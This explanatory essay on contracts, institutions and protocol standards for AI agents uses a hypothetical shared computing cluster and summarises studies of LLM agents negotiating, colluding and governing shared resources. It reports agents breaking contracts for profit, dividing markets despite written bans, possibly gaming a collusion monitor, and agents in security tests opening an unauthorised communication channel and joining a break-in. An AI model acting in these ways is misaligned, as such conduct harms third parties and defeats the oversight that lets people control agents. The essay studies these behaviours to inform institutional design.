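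Language models do not reliably foresee what could go wrong with a contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) introduced *ContractSim*, a test suite in which pairs of agents negotiated a supply contract and then carried it out over several steps. When little could go wrong, the agents agreed on efficient terms. Under high uncertainty, they often agreed on terms that were wasteful, bad for one side or impossible to satisfy, and they did worse than simple rules of thumb. They also frequently broke contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet.

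Somebody then has to decide what the contract means. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article, argues that language models are very good at filling gaps in contracts that people wrote, because such contracts are redundant enough for a reader to reconstruct what is missing. It limits its recommendations to those contracts. A short file of squares and colours has almost no redundancy, so a judge would have little from which to reconstruct missing terms.

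The judge can also make mistakes. If it catches only half of all padding, a payment of 2 averages out to 1, which cancels the gain from padding. Raising the payment to 4 would deter padding even if the judge caught only slightly more than a quarter of it. But a larger payment also increases the loss from a false accusation. If the judge misread Brook's unusual jobs 5 per cent of the time and never misread Alder's, Brook would lose an average of 0.2 points a night despite doing nothing wrong.

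In CT-Bench, the judge wrongly approved only 3 of the 1,155 moves it allowed under ordinary-language contracts. This figure doesn't include moves it may have wrongly refused. Checking whether a conversation mentions a particular square is also much easier than deciding whether a job needed a reserve.

Even a correct ruling doesn't help if nobody can collect the payment. In CoopEval and CT-Bench, the game deducted points automatically, but Brook could refuse to pay or have no money. Before the first night, the companies could each place a deposit with someone both trust. This would tie up money but settle small claims without a court. For larger disputes, they would need a standing body with the power to punish.

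#### Facts that nobody can prove

Sometimes both parties can see what happened but neither can prove it to a judge. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye et al., 2026) studies this case with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. No court can verify the adaptation, so the price can't depend on it. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller does better to take it than to get nothing. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the product. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

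An option can solve this problem. Suppose the buyer can either buy the product for $15,000 or go without it. The buyer will pay that price only for an adapted product, so the seller adapts it and earns $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and then make its own offer, it can again offer $1,000, and the option no longer protects the seller.

The agents behaved almost exactly as this reasoning predicts. All 288 sellers adapted the product under the fixed option, and none of 288 did when the buyer could renegotiate. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, 91 per cent of pairs invested under the fixed option and 67 per cent under the renegotiable one, compared with 42 per cent without a contract. The renegotiable contract seems to have helped people even though the buyer could ignore it. It had no such effect on the agents, even without the instruction to maximise profit.

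A contract could even prevent investment. When Yao and colleagues let the seller name the final price, all 192 sellers adapted the product without a contract, since they could then charge nearly its full value of $22,000. Under the renegotiable option, none of 192 adapted it. The buyer would have used its right to buy the adapted product for $15,000, leaving the seller with $7,000, less than the $10,000 or so it could get by selling an unadapted one. All these games were single encounters with one final offer, so they don't show what agents would do if they expected to deal with each other again.

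Alder and Brook need to be able to revise their contract when the supplier warns of failures, but a contract that either side can reopen at will may not protect either of them. They could list in advance the events that allow a revision and leave the other terms fixed.

#### Code or ordinary language

Code works well for terms that the scheduler can check from its own log. The agents can't argue about the wording or renegotiate the terms halfway through the night. Ordinary language can cover reserves, emergencies and good faith without listing every case, but the agents then have to rely on a judge.

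In CT-Bench, contracts written in code did better than contracts in ordinary language, although both covered about the same number of squares, 2.6 per game on mutually dependent boards, where players needed four. Players had to arrange the rest during the game. Under ordinary-language contracts they proposed fewer than half as many extra arrangements as under code, and when they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under code. The models seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it already covered what they needed. Part of the advantage of code may have come from showing players a summary to confirm, which the ordinary-language version did not do.

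Alder and Brook could borrow this step whichever form they choose, by having the agents negotiate in ordinary language and then confirm a precise list of terms. The agents would still have to check the list. In one CT-Bench negotiation, a GPT-4.1 agent twice offered red chips for squares that weren't red, and its partner noticed both times. If the partner had missed the errors, a clear contract would have left it stuck on the board.

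## Institutions that monitor, punish and change the rules

Because a contract can't cover every situation, Alder and Brook also need an institution that can keep applying and revising the rules. An institution has seven parts, and the companies would have to assign each one to someone.

| Part | Who could perform it on the cluster | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Both companies approve each tenant, and each tenant registers its agents | One tenant registers ten agents and collects ten shares |
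| Rules | Managers write them, and the scheduler runs the current version | The agents follow different versions and their jobs collide |
| Monitoring | The scheduler compares the hours each agent requested with the hours its job used | Nobody notices padding, so both agents have reason to pad |
| Judgement | An outside engineer decides whether an overrun was padding | Honest agents pay fines, or padding goes free |
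| Graded penalties | The firm that holds the deposits deducts 2 points, then 4, then suspends the agent for a night | A ruling costs the offender nothing |
| Appeal | An engineer from a different firm rehears the case | The first engineer's mistakes stand |
| Amendment | Managers from both companies meet every quarter | The charges stay the same after Brook's workload doubles |

Penalties rise in steps because monitoring is imperfect. Suppose the scheduler flags an agent on half of the nights when it pads and, by mistake, on 5 per cent of the nights when it doesn't. If one flag is enough for a suspension, an agent that always pads is suspended after two nights on average and an honest one after 20. If suspension requires flags on two consecutive nights, the averages rise to six nights for the padding agent and 420 for the honest one.

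These figures assume that mistakes on different nights are unrelated. If the scheduler misreads a type of job that Brook runs all week, it will flag Brook every night, and only an appeal can correct this. The appeal also has to be independent. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that AI agents that look separate may share an underlying model and its errors, so a second copy of the model that made the first ruling would be a poor judge of the appeal.

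### Ostrom's principles as a checklist

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and in 1990 she published eight principles for governing such resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that long-lasting arrangements tend to follow these principles and failed ones tend to violate them. The cluster resembles these resources because Brook can't use an hour that Alder uses. The table follows the short definitions in *From Firms to Computation* (2025) and adds what each principle assumes about the members.

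| Principle | On the cluster | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The lease lists the machines and the tenants | Members can't copy themselves |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The rules allow for Alder's five o'clock deadline | Nothing specific to people |
| Those affected by the rules can help change them | Both companies vote on charges | Each member has one voice and lasting interests |
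| Monitors answer to the users | Both companies can inspect the scheduler's log | Users can keep up with what happens |
| Penalties that fit the offence | 2 points, then 4, then suspension | The offender feels the penalty and remembers it |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An engineer is on call | A few hours is quick |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves | The supplier and the courts accept the lease | Members have legal standing |
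| Several layers of organisation in larger systems | The data centre's rules apply above the cluster's | Nothing specific to people |

Because a developer can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, Törnberg would hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable, as identity binding does, and record what each agent did and which model ran it. On the cluster, this fixes the problems with the first, third and fifth principles, because votes and fines then apply to companies.

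It doesn't solve the problem of speed. Three hours is quick for a human engineer to rule on a dispute, but a dispute that starts at two in the morning would still be unresolved at Alder's deadline.

### Electronic institutions

Researchers were building institutions for software agents long before language models. In 1995 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", restrictions that a designer imposes on agents to prevent bad outcomes while leaving them otherwise free. Later work produced electronic institutions, in which software enforces each agent's role and the moves open to it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes the main tools. Designers specified the roles, rules and order of messages in ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI then ran the institution by passing messages between agents and applying sanctions. AMELI worked the same way whatever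 was inside the agents, which makes the approach attractive for systems that mix different kinds of agents.

A program like AMELI could give Alder's and Brook's agents the role of tenant, accept one request from each between nine and ten in the evening, and block everything else. Researchers call this regimentation, because it makes a forbidden move impossible. Regimentation can't stop padding, since a request for 400 machine-hours looks the same whether or not it is padded. The institution has to let the request through, compare it with the hours used, and punish any padding afterwards, which researchers call enforcement.

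The main limit of this approach was that designers had to foresee every move an agent might need. If they left out a message for precautionary reserves, Brook's agent would have to do without a reserve or disguise one as an ordinary request.

A language model could explain the problem in a sentence, but a translation layer must still turn that sentence into an action the scheduler can carry out. Rehm (2026) points out in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that this layer loses or garbles any proposal its builder didn't plan for.

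### A market with three kinds of rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a modern version of this approach in a companion paper from January, also titled *Institutional AI*. They simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products and decided each round how much of each to make.

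The experiment builds on one by R. Y. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose figures show why the firms might collude. Suppose the first firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the second firm's costs are the reverse. Each product sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total quantity of that product the two firms make.

| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
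| First firm's output of A and B | 46.7 and 26.7 | 60 and 0 |
| Price of each product | $63.30 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The competitive outcome is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. If the firms divide the market instead, each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, and buyers get fewer goods at higher prices. Either firm could then earn another $200 in a round by making 20 units of the other's product, so the arrangement lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate.

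Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 when the two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the average. It is 0 when the firm produces equal amounts of both and 1 when it produces only one. For each measure, they reported the excess over the competitive level as a fraction of that level. When the firms in the example divide the market, concentration rises from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86, and specialisation rises from 0.27 to 1, an excess of 2.67.

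They then placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A specialisation excess above 1.5 or a concentration excess above 0.8 was enough for tier 4, as was a combination of somewhat lower values.

#### The three regimes

In the first regime, the agents had no rules beyond an instruction to maximise long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also contained a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. The agents were warned that someone might be monitoring them, but nobody enforced the ban.

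The third regime used a governance graph, a public file that listed the statuses a firm could have and the permitted changes between them. A firm could move from active to warned, fined and then suspended, and could also move back. One program, the Oracle, checked market data for suspicious patterns, such as both firms changing output together or each specialising in one product. Another program, the Controller, applied the penalties in the file and recorded them in a permanent log.

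Fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Suspension forced a firm's production to zero for several rounds. After two rounds of good behaviour, a firm earned a credit that it could use to lower its fine by one level. In every round, each agent saw its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

Whether a fine deters depends on both its size and the chance of paying it, as with the payment for padding. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A 75 per cent fine takes $1,350 of a firm's $1,800, so it deters if the chance of paying it in a given round is above about 26 per cent. A 35 per cent fine takes $630, so it deters only if that chance is above 56 per cent.

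#### Results

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two firms used the same model in half of the runs and models from different developers in the other half.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitored rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
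| Concentration excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Specialisation excess, for the more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it. Monitored rules reduced the average tier in all six pairings. Without rules, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, and they improved about as much when rules were added. This is encouraging for an institution whose members use different models.

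The agents still had to experience the penalties. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough. Every monitored run ended with at least mild signs of collusion.

The design has a serious weakness, because the Oracle looked for the same patterns that the researchers used to score the results. Its notices even included advice to diversify across products. Two firms could have followed that advice and lowered their score while still keeping total output down. Profits fell by 16 per cent, but an unknown part of that came from the fines, so the fall doesn't show how much buyers gained.

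The monitored agents also received feedback every round, which the agents under the written ban did not. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the penalties mattered. The researchers also tuned the fines and credits in the same market, though they collected the final results afterwards.

Two firms that can't talk to each other are an easy case for a monitor. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and they leave larger markets and direct communication to future work. Their institution also lacks two of the seven parts. A firm could recover its good standing, but it could not appeal against a ruling, and nobody could amend the rules during a run.

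### When agents manage a shared resource themselves

In the Cournot market, the researchers wrote the rules and software enforced them. Other experiments leave more of the work of making and enforcing rules to the agents. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit.

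If each agent catches 10 tons, the 50 left grow back to 100 and they can keep fishing forever. If each catches 12, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is less than the 60 they want to catch.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested never lasted the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3 per cent of runs. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and models lasted longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents after three months, the group's survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to fish less.

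Several later models preserve a similar resource when all the agents have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), GPT-5, o3 and others did so in every run, though restraint was easier than in GovSim because agents also earned a share of whatever they left in the pool. Most groups failed when one agent, the "king", could move last and take everything that remained. GPT-5 never lasted the full twelve rounds under this rule. Across eleven models, survival fell by 72.7 per cent on average with a king, compared with 34.5 per cent when the last mover had the same limit as everyone else.

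In separate tests, the models could calculate how the resource would grow, so better arithmetic wouldn't have saved it. For Alder and Brook, a firm limit on what each tenant can take looks more important than teaching the agents about scarcity.

#### Punishing, electing and legislating

An institution can also fail because its members won't punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and fines and a group that didn't. Punishing cost an agent 1 token and took 3 from its target. People in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Among the models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o never punished, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 rarely did. These models still contributed well, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, joined the group with fines only 28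 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens. On the cluster, collecting penalties automatically from a deposit would be safer than relying on Brook's agent to pay to punish Alder's.

Leaders can help too. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups in a version of GovSim lasted more than twice as long with elected leaders as with none. In some tests, groups did even better with a permanent leader whom the researchers had instructed to care about the group. But groups with a permanent, selfish leader collapsed almost at once, and elections give a group a way to replace such a leader.

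Rehm let five agents write their own laws as short Python programs. Other software tested each law on a copy of the fishery, the agents voted, and each approved law applied in every later round. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

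In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 units, while the five agents needed 35. Only 2.5 per cent of groups survived under self-government. The agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could survive, but nearly always voted these proposals down. Extended reasoning raised survival to 27.5 per cent, as did starting with 100 units in a common treasury. With the treasury, nearly all the successful groups kept all five members. A reserve fund may therefore help Alder and Brook more in a bad month than a better voting procedure would.

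The way a proposal appeared on the ballot strongly affected how agents voted. Rehm varied when one expulsion law would take effect. Voters approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw the later version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had understood the law. In another test, when the fishery was failing, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading an added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after reading one about self-interest.

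### Who should write the rules

Developers can reach every copy of their models and train rules into them. But Alder's and Brook's developers may write conflicting rules, and neither company has a vote on those rules. Edelman and colleagues object that written principles are often too vague for new situations, so developers have to keep patching them after they fail. The Cournot experiment also suggests that a rule in a prompt may not restrain an agent whose instructions reward breaking it, though it didn't test rules trained into a model.

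Unlike a private institution, a state can seize money from a company that refuses to pay, and it can protect people outside the agreement, such as the buyers in the Cournot market. But states act slowly. Edelman and colleagues note that regulation and democratic feedback take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

Principals have a claim to help write the rules because they answer for what their agents do. Liu cites American laws on electronic transactions that treat a software agent as a tool of the person using it, and a 2024 United Nations model law that takes the same approach to automated contracts. If Alder must honour a deal that its agent makes, Alder should have a say in the rules for making deals. Liu would leave routine exchanges to agents and have people authorise commitments and settle disagreements. But principals may write rules that benefit themselves at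 everyone else's expense, as two firms do when they divide a market between them.

The agents' own claim to a say in changing the rules rests partly on Ostrom's third principle, that those affected by rules should help change them. Agents also see problems first and can respond at once. But Alder and Brook are the ones who gain or lose from what happens on the cluster, so the principle supports the companies' claim unless the agents have interests of their own that deserve weight. An agent's vote is also a weak basis for authority if one sentence in its prompt can reverse it.

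Agents can organise themselves effectively for purposes that nobody approved. Törnberg describes how about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026 found an unauthorised way to communicate, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that people must keep authority over an institution's goals and acceptable risks, while agents decide how to pursue those goals. The people who hold this authority must answer to those it affects. Experiments can show whether agents respect a goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate.

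### Changing a rule in the middle of the night

Ostrom distinguished between everyday rules, rules for making those rules, and rules about who holds authority. Törnberg uses this distinction to decide where people are needed. Alder and Brook could use it to decide which changes can wait for a meeting.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How many machines each job gets tonight | The agents, at any time |
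| Collective-choice | The charge for padding, or the size of a reserve | The agents within set limits, until the next meeting |
| Constitutional | Who belongs, who judges, and what the limits are | Both companies, at a meeting |

If the supplier warns of failures at one in the morning, the two agents could agree to allow reserves of up to 20 machines until noon, when the change would expire unless the managers renewed it. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents, which keeps its rules in a numbered, machine-readable file and logs decisions publicly. A similar file would show which rule applied on the cluster at any moment.

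The limits have to cover the total change as well as each step. If the agents could raise the charge for padding by 10 per cent a night, they could more than double it in eight nights without breaking the limit. The companies could prevent this by measuring every change from the last version that people approved.

The managers also need to see what a rule would do on a night when machines fail. A charge that looks harmless when the cluster is half empty might then cost Brook a lot of money. Rehm's results suggest that a plain warning helps only partly. When the ballot stated which agent the delayed law would remove, approval fell from 55 to 33 per cent, still far above the 8 per cent for immediate removal. People may respond differently, but the companies could test each proposed rule on records from their worst nights before voting.

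Each company could have a manager on duty with the power to restore the last approved rules in an emergency, which is much faster than agreeing on new ones. But a company could also use this power as leverage in bargaining. For example, Brook's manager might restore the old rules just when Alder needed the new ones for its forecast. The lease could let running jobs finish under the rules they started with, and require whoever used the power to explain why to the other company the next morning.

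## Why common standards win, split or die

Alder and Brook can rewrite the rules of their own cluster at a quarterly meeting. They have much less say over the protocols their agents use with everyone else, because the value of such a protocol depends on how many other companies use it.

Economists call this a network effect. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes direct from indirect effects. A direct effect arises when users gain from reaching one another, as on a telephone network. An indirect effect works through a related market. For example, the more people buy one type of computer, the more software other firms write for it. An agent protocol can have both effects, since each new adopter gives Alder's agent another possible partner and gives programmers more reason to write toolkits and directories.

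Suppose 20 companies are each considering a message protocol. A company that adopts it loses 5 points and gains 1 for every other adopter. If all 20 adopt, each ends up with 19 − 5 = 14 points, but a company that adopts alone loses 5. Universal adoption and no adoption are both equilibria, although every company prefers the first. A company has reason to adopt only if it expects more than five others to join, so the outcome depends on what the companies expect of one another. Once enough of them expect success, the rest follow, which economists call tipping.

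The first step is much easier if the protocol is useful to a company that adopts it alone. If it were worth 6 points even without partners, the first adopter would gain a point immediately. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) cites this as one explanation for the success of the video recorder, which was useful to its owner even if the neighbours didn't have one.

Switching costs make a choice hard to undo. They arise when a customer has made an investment that suits only its current supplier and would have to repeat it to switch. Alder might have to rewrite its adapters, repeat its security tests and retrain its staff. Farrell and Klemperer quote a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then head of Intel, that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to displace what people already use.

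Early choices can therefore matter more than later ones. Suppose ten companies choose in turn between two protocols, Oak and Reed, and each earns 1 point for every other company on the same protocol. The first three companies earn an extra point from Oak, while the other seven would earn 2 extra points from Reed. The first three choose Oak. The other seven would then get 9 points each on Oak, or 8 each if they all chose Reed, so they choose Oak too. If the first three had chosen Reed, they would have earned 9 points each instead of 10, but the other seven would have earned 11 each instead of 9. Nobody makes a mistake, yet the total is 93 points instead of a possible 104. Klemperer calls this "excess early power".

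### Two developers and two standards

Now suppose that Alder's developer wrote Oak, Brook's developer wrote Reed, and each has built products on its own protocol. Both would earn more if their agents could work together, but each would prefer the other to do the converting. *The Economics of Networks* describes this kind of choice as a game in which each firm earns most when the industry adopts its standard, and less from disagreement than from either standard. With the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky, the game looks like this:

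| | Brook's developer chooses Oak | Brook's developer chooses Reed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's developer chooses Oak** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alder's developer chooses Reed** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the developers choose at the same time without talking, they may end up in the same mixed equilibrium as the agents in the scheduling game. In that equilibrium, they fail to match 52 per cent of the time (36 per cent when both insist on their own protocol and 16 per cent when both give way), and each earns only 1.2 points on average.

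A developer can solve the problem for itself by moving first. If Alder's developer ships Oak to thousands of customers and can't afford to withdraw it, Brook's developer does best to adopt Oak too, so Alder's developer gets 3 and Brook's gets 2. But both developers can see this, and if they launch competing standards in the same month, both get nothing, much like agents in a commitment race.

A side payment can make the result fairer. Alder's developer could pay half a point to have Oak as the standard, leaving each developer with 2.5 points. But *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) explains that standards bodies discourage such payments. Consumers seldom take part in the talks, so payments between rivals could break competition law. Firms might also submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them.

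Without payments, a committee can turn into a contest of patience. Suppose the developers keep talking until one gives in, and each month of delay reduces the value of any agreement by 1 per cent. Giving in today is worth 2 points. Waiting another month loses about 0.02 points but gains 1 point if the other side gives in, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2 per cent. In the symmetric equilibrium, each developer gives in with a probability of about 2 per cent a month. The talks then last about 25 months on average, and the delay destroys a fifth of the value, so each developer expects 2 points. If each month of delay reduced the value by 2 per cent instead, the talks would last half as long and the total loss would be the same. Negotiating faster wouldn't reduce this loss, because it depends on how much better it is to win than to lose.

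| How the developers choose | Alder's developer expects | Brook's developer expects |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time, without talking | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Alder's developer moves first | 3 | 2 |
| Oak, with a side payment of half a point | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A committee in which both hold out | 2 | 2 |
| An immediate coin toss | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee with a market in which firms make irrevocable choices without talking. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even after they count the value of speed. A mixed system, in which two firms negotiate but either may launch its protocol at any time, does better still because a launch can end a deadlock, although both firms might launch at once.

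The coin toss looks best in the table because Oak and Reed are equally good. If one is better and only its developer knows how good it is, holding out can reveal the better proposal, because a developer with a strong proposal gains more from winning. Farrell and Simcoe show that the better proposal then wins after a delay. The delay grows with vested interest, which is how much more the winner gets than the loser. The table applies their formula to two proposals whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a fixed maximum, with 100 per cent meaning that the better one is adopted immediately.

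| The winner gets | Value from holding out | Value from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the loser | 88% | 75% |
| 2 times as much | 80% | 75% |
| 3 times as much | 69% | 75% |

Committees therefore work best while little is at stake for any one member. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence that Internet Engineering Task Force decisions took longer when participants held more patents or when more participants came from companies. One remedy they mention is to seek agreement before vested interests develop. Farrell and Simcoe add another, which is to give a neutral member a tie-breaking vote.

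### Power and the choice between good standards

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that economists who study international rules have concentrated on how parties can escape outcomes that are bad for all of them. In global communications, he finds, states mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can do better without another doing worse. In the developers' game, both choosing Oak and both choosing Reed are on the frontier, so no redesign will make both developers happy with the same one.

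Power can settle which standard both developers adopt. Suppose the game is the same except that Alder's developer has so many customers that it earns 2.5 points from Oak even if Brook's developer refuses to adopt it. Alder's developer now does better with Oak whatever Brook's developer does. Brook's developer can join and get 2 points or stay out and get nothing, so it joins. This happens without any threat, and it would happen even if Reed were slightly better designed.

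Krasner's cases differ in how evenly power was spread. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. States did agree on rules for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, where one state acting alone could not get what it wanted. These rules caused little conflict while the aim was to avoid interference or incompatible equipment, but they became contentious when new technology changed who had power and who stood to gain. Krasner thinks every state would have been worse off without institutions, but that relative power explains their terms better than efficiency does.

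His argument is strongest where the parties can't compensate one another. When companies can sign contracts, a large developer may still prefer to share some of its gain to avoid years of resistance.

### The telegraph union of 1865

In the 1850s, telegraph operators often had to stop messages at the border and translate them into the next country's code, according to UN Today's *From the telegraph to digital*. Governments made regional agreements to reduce this problem, and by 1865 they wanted one agreement to replace them all. The French government invited the European states to Paris, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose predecessor they founded there.

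The delegates negotiated for two and a half months and signed the International Telegraph Convention on 17 May. geneve-int.ch's *1 March* lists twenty signatories, from France, Russia and Turkey down to Baden and the city of Hamburg. The convention made Morse code the international telegraph alphabet, protected the secrecy of messages and gave everyone the right to use the service. Separate regulations covered how equipment would connect, how operators would work and how states would settle accounts.

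This worked because a few parties agreed and each could do what it promised. In most of these countries the state ran the telegraph, so a government that signed could order its operators to comply. *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965) notes that England, where private companies ran the telegraph, was the only country France did not invite. Countries also gained much more from a common code than they lost by giving up a local one. The rules on accounts dealt with much of the remaining disagreement by setting how countries shared the money from a message that crossed several of them, which worked somewhat like a side payment.

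### The Internet protocols against OSI

In computer networking, by contrast, the standard with official backing lost. In the late 1970s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete family of protocols for connecting computers from different makers. Telephone authorities and governments supported it. Its rival was TCP/IP, which researchers funded by the US Department of Defense had developed for their own networks.

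OSI's committees had to satisfy both telephone companies and computer makers. The telephone companies wanted the network to set up a connection before carrying data, as it does for a phone call, while many computer makers wanted it to route each packet of data separately. The committees put both methods in the standard, along with five versions of the protocol that manages delivery, so two products could both follow OSI and still fail to connect.

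TCP/IP was already running by then. The ARPANET, the US research network, switched to it on 1 January 1983, and later that year the University of California, Berkeley, included it in a version of the Unix operating system that many universities used. A university that installed it could immediately connect its own machines, even if no one else had adopted it, and could also reach a growing number of other sites. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. Agencies could comply by buying OSI products and still use TCP/IP, and the government dropped the rule in 1995.

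TCP/IP won because its installed base grew while the official committees were still writing OSI. But the Internet Engineering Task Force, which looked after TCP/IP, was also a committee. It required separately written programs to work together before a protocol could reach the later stages of approval, so its members argued about software that already existed. This resembles the mixture of talks and launches that Farrell and Saloner favoured. Part of the OSI work survives in the digital certificates that secure websites, whose format comes from X.509, a standard that grew out of the same official effort.

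### FIPA and the missing users

FIPA, the standards body for software agents, began in Switzerland in 1996. Much like today's agent protocols, it aimed to let separately built agents find one another, exchange messages and work together. Its members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM, BT, Sun Microsystems and Fujitsu, and several agent platforms implemented its specifications, but it never gained the commercial support it sought. The Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the engineering association IEEE took its place.

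FIPA's standard never spread beyond its early adopters. FIPA wrote much of it before many businesses had agents with any reason to deal with other companies' agents. A company that ran agents only on its own machines gained little from a format meant for outsiders, so the standard was worth little to anyone who adopted it alone. Large members could easily join the talks without building their products on the result.

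Other explanations are plausible. Outsiders couldn't check FIPA's definitions of what a message meant, and web services gave companies a simpler way to connect their software. It is hard to say how much each contributed, but FIPA's history shows that a long list of well-known members is weak evidence that a standard will be used.

### Agent protocols in 2026

MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, can benefit a company that adopts it alone, an advantage that FIPA lacked. Brook can write an MCP connection to its own scheduler and benefit the same day, even if no other company uses the protocol. A2A is much less useful to Brook until another agent responds through it. The theory therefore predicts that MCP will grow faster, and the available figures are consistent with that. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP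 tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. MCP has thus already spread beyond the products of Anthropic, which introduced it, to ChatGPT, which is made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

The figure measures growth at one company from an unstated starting point, and a single user request can lead to several calls. But it does measure use, which is more informative than the number of supporters.

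More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the project's August announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026). But only 5 of 22 AI firms use it, according to Rijo in a picture caption from November.

| | More than 150 | 5 of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Organisations that back A2A | AI firms that use A2A |
| Out of how many | No total given | 22 firms |
| What could mislead | "Backed" has no definition, so it may cover anything from a public endorsement to a working product | The result depends on which firms are on the list |

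Both figures can be correct. A consultancy that endorses A2A could count toward the 150 even if its agents never send a message. A bank could use A2A every day through its cloud provider without appearing on any list of AI firms. According to the announcement, Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry have built in support for A2A, and it runs in supply chains and financial services. That already goes further than FIPA did. The list of supporters has also grown from the more than 50 technology partners Google cited at the launch in April 2025.

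Because of network effects, partial adoption is less useful than it sounds. Twenty-two firms form 231 possible pairs, but the five that use A2A form only ten. So 23 per cent of the firms use the protocol, but only 4 per cent of the pairs could communicate through it. The best measure would be the number of tasks agents complete each month for other companies' agents, which neither figure includes.

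#### Where standards are splitting

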